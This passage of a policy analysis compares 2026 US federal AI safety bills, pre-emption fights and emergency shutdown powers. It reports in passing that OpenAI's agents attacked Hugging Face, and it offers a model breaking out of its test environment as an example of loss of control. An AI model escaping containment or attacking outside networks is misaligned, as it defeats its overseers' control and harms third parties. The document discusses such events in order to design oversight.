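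His own patience lasted less than six months. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors with access like that of employees
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

The first two principles were broadly in the June plan, but the other three go beyond it. Amodei had become convinced that the industry needed to slow down, which he had not proposed in June. He revised his advice quickly when his view of the danger changed, so the charge that he was simply stalling looks weak. But Congress had not passed the June measures by the time he called for stronger ones. If each step takes Congress a year or more, it can't keep up with advice that changes twice a year.

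### The proposals and their status

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the earliest, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

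On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five cosponsors including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two are still talking but that he has not formally joined the new version.

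A bipartisan group of three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

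Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block "unacceptable risks", which sounds easier to use. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

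| Proposal | Status in early December | Main duties | What could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Disclosure, incident reports, licensed auditors | No clear power | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House | Disclosure, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | The Commerce Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
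| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Trahan | Evaluation by independent bodies, but no binding federal safety standards | A federal power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate | Evaluation by independent bodies | Refusal of the approval needed for release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards | The Commerce Secretary's judgement that a release is too dangerous | Leaves stronger laws in place |
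| Anthropic's leaked bill | Unpublished draft, to be rewritten | Evaluation by outsiders who need no licence | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws |

Illinois's new law lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors and sets only vague standards for the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers, and thinks a federal agency that could license auditors and revoke their licences might prevent this. Anthropic's leaked bill would have given up the protection of licensing.

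Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, though he did not think Congress should pass it as written. Its disclosure rules would have improved on California's, which xAI meets with a cursory safety framework, because the Commerce Department could have set minimum quality standards. But he found the enforcement weak. A developer might have been fined for failing to hire an auditor, yet might not have had to act meaningfully on the auditor's findings.

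### A number, a test or an official

A conditional law can use at least three kinds of trigger. It can take effect when a model passes a certain size, when the model fails a test, or when an official decides it is dangerous.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its ordinary duties on the amount of computing used in training. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model when it is released and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with larger revenue and spending must also publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits. An official may raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, even though developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. The bill would therefore be slow to cover the smaller, cheaper models that Governor Newsom worried about.

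But the bill would have closed the gap that California found in its own law after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but a model that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company seems a clear example.

The July bill's strictest measure lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes the bill a conditional law, although the condition is largely a matter of judgement. The bill uses the same death and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and defines an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

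Read literally, that definition requires only that the risk be present, so the Secretary could act on a worrying laboratory result. But a court might give "imminent" its everyday meaning and require signs that an attack was close. The power would then be of little use against a model whose dangers had appeared only in tests.

An official's finding can cover a danger that nobody listed in advance. A fixed set of tests might miss such a danger, as Anthropic's thresholds missed hacking. But the law provides only that the Secretary "may" act, as the 2004 spaceflight law allowed rules after an accident without requiring any. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

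This discretion could increase the expected loss in the earlier illustration, which assumed that a conditional law always took effect once someone detected the danger. If detection works 60 percent of the time and the Secretary acts in only half of those cases, the expected loss is 82.3, the same as for a legislature that waits and acts half the time. The Secretary would have to act in more than about 57 percent of detected cases to do better than the early rule.

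Of the bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to using a test result as its trigger. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before anyone used them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill is also the closest match to Amodei's November principles, and its sponsors published their outline 11 days before his essay.

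Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The strict duty applies from the start and approval lifts it, so this isn't a conditional law in the usual sense. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise describes the administration's current framework as "voluntary" in name only.

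### One model under two bills

Suppose a company has earned $20 billion over the past three years and spent $30 billion on AI. It finishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and its tests suggest that the model can break into weakly defended company networks without help. The company wants to release it in four weeks. Suppose too that the law has been in force for three years, so all its duties have taken effect.

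Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company is in the top tier because it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must already have hired a licensed verifier with access to its records, staff and systems. If the verifier decides that the new ability has made its last favourable report out of date, the verifier has seven days to tell the company and the Commerce Department. The company has seven days to describe a remedy, and the verifier has another seven to judge it. The company must send its answer and the verifier's opinion to the department within 21 days of receiving the report.

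All this could take 28 days, and nothing in it stops the company from releasing the model on schedule. The bill has the weakness Bullock found in the earlier draft. In this part of the bill, the company can be fined for failing to send a report or refusing access, but not for leaving a known weakness in place. (It could be fined separately for breaking its own published framework.)

If the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to produce the evidence and justify the order. A final order can then last another 90 days, so the government could hold the model back for up to 135 days before it needed to make a fresh finding.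 Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff could use it. If the safety standards covered hacking, the company would have to fix the model or keep it off the market. If they didn't, the Secretary would decide, as under the FRONTIER Act, but based on the government's own test results. The company would also be liable if the model later attacked someone else's network on its own.

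The two bills would differ much less in their first year. The July bill sets no delay for its emergency orders, and similar powers in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could take even longer. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a company would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. If that first licence came three months after the rules, the company could wait 21 months before hiring a verifier.

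If a company finished a model three months after either law passed, the Secretary could therefore stop it, but no inspector would have a duty to report the danger. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the company to publish its risk assessments when it released the model.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the government could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on those grounds. It would have had to give written reasons and offer a hearing, but it could still have acted within a day.

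### The argument over state laws

The proposals changed most on pre-emption. Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and according to Bullock, he tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept some form of pre-emption. He then persuaded Trahan, who says the announcement of Mythos's abilities prompted her to support the draft.

Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced state laws on the same subjects. He opposed the June draft because it would preempt any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. No earlier federal law uses that phrase, so it was unclear how broadly courts would read it.

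The July bill came close to his exchange, since it overrode state laws on only those three subjects. States could still have protected children, regulated the use of AI and enforced general laws. The sponsors wanted a single national standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, so its override would have lasted until Congress repealed it. California could no longer have required the independent testing that its governor recommended in November. State safety standards and shutdown orders might have survived, since the bill doesn't mention them, but California would have struggled to enforce them without tests.

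In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The groups also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set safety standards. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, a change Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

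The shift may have made a law less likely to pass soon. Obernolte, who led the July bill and its pre-emption clause, isn't a sponsor of the revised version, and the MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor. Only one Republican has so far supported a strong bill without pre-emption, the SAFE AI Act.

### Do chances to legislate pass?

People who want early rules often say that a legislature gets only a few good chances to act, and recent history gives them some support. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, and governments gathered for the first global safety summit. According to CSIS, the politics then changed sharply, until the federal government was opposing state efforts to regulate frontier AI. Anyone who waited in 2023 for better evidence had to make the case again to a much less sympathetic government.

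Another chance seemed to come on September 10, 2026, when Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump's voluntary Accord came at the end of the month, weeks after he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". In early December, Hashim and colleagues listed three serious bills, and the Senate draft was not among them.

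The House moved faster at first. The FRONTIER Act came seven weeks after the June draft. But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the MONITOR Act had 31 days to become law before it would need to be reintroduced. The Democrats won control of the next Congress in the midterm elections, which should help the newer bills. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles much technology policy, has already published six principles for AI governance (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). But Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses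 to override him.

Political spending could also make legislation harder to pass as the industry grows. In their newsletter, Transformer, Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending on the 2028 elections to far exceed midterm spending. Some of the money will support regulation, including money Anthropic has promised, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

Agencies can also take years to write the rules a law requires. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks. The agency responsible proposed its rules in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for final ones. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write several sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. If they took as long as the cyber agency, the emergency orders would be the only strong protection for years.

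### Alarm as a second chance

The events of 2026 also support the opposite view, that a frightening event gives legislators another chance. Mythos led Trahan to join the negotiations. On 23 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In his June essay, Amodei described a "unique window of opportunity" created by clear evidence of danger, early signs of AI's economic effects and a public backlash against unregulated AI.

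The political mood of 2023 had therefore returned within about three years, with stronger proposals. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside developers' offices, whereas SB 1047 would have left developers to judge their own models. People who waited can fairly say they ended up with better-designed bills, aimed at dangers that more people now accept are real.

But a second chance only helps if Congress takes it, and so far alarm has changed which bills members propose more than which ones they pass. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected subjects, listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed to act and is still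 failing.

A legislature that expects such chances to be brief can use one to create powers for later. Bullock makes this argument for a federal law, even if the Commerce Department runs it badly at first. If later events persuaded officials to take the danger seriously, they would already have a statute to use and wouldn't have to improvise as they did in June. This may be the most acceptable kind of early law to people who would rather wait, since the burdensome step of using the powers can be left until the evidence is stronger. It still depends on an official who is willing to use them.

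Dean Ball's 18-month timetable, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, ends in October 2027. Only a federal law granting emergency powers could meet it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of its new session, most of the duties would begin in July 2028, nine months too late, but the Secretary's emergency powers would be available almost at once.
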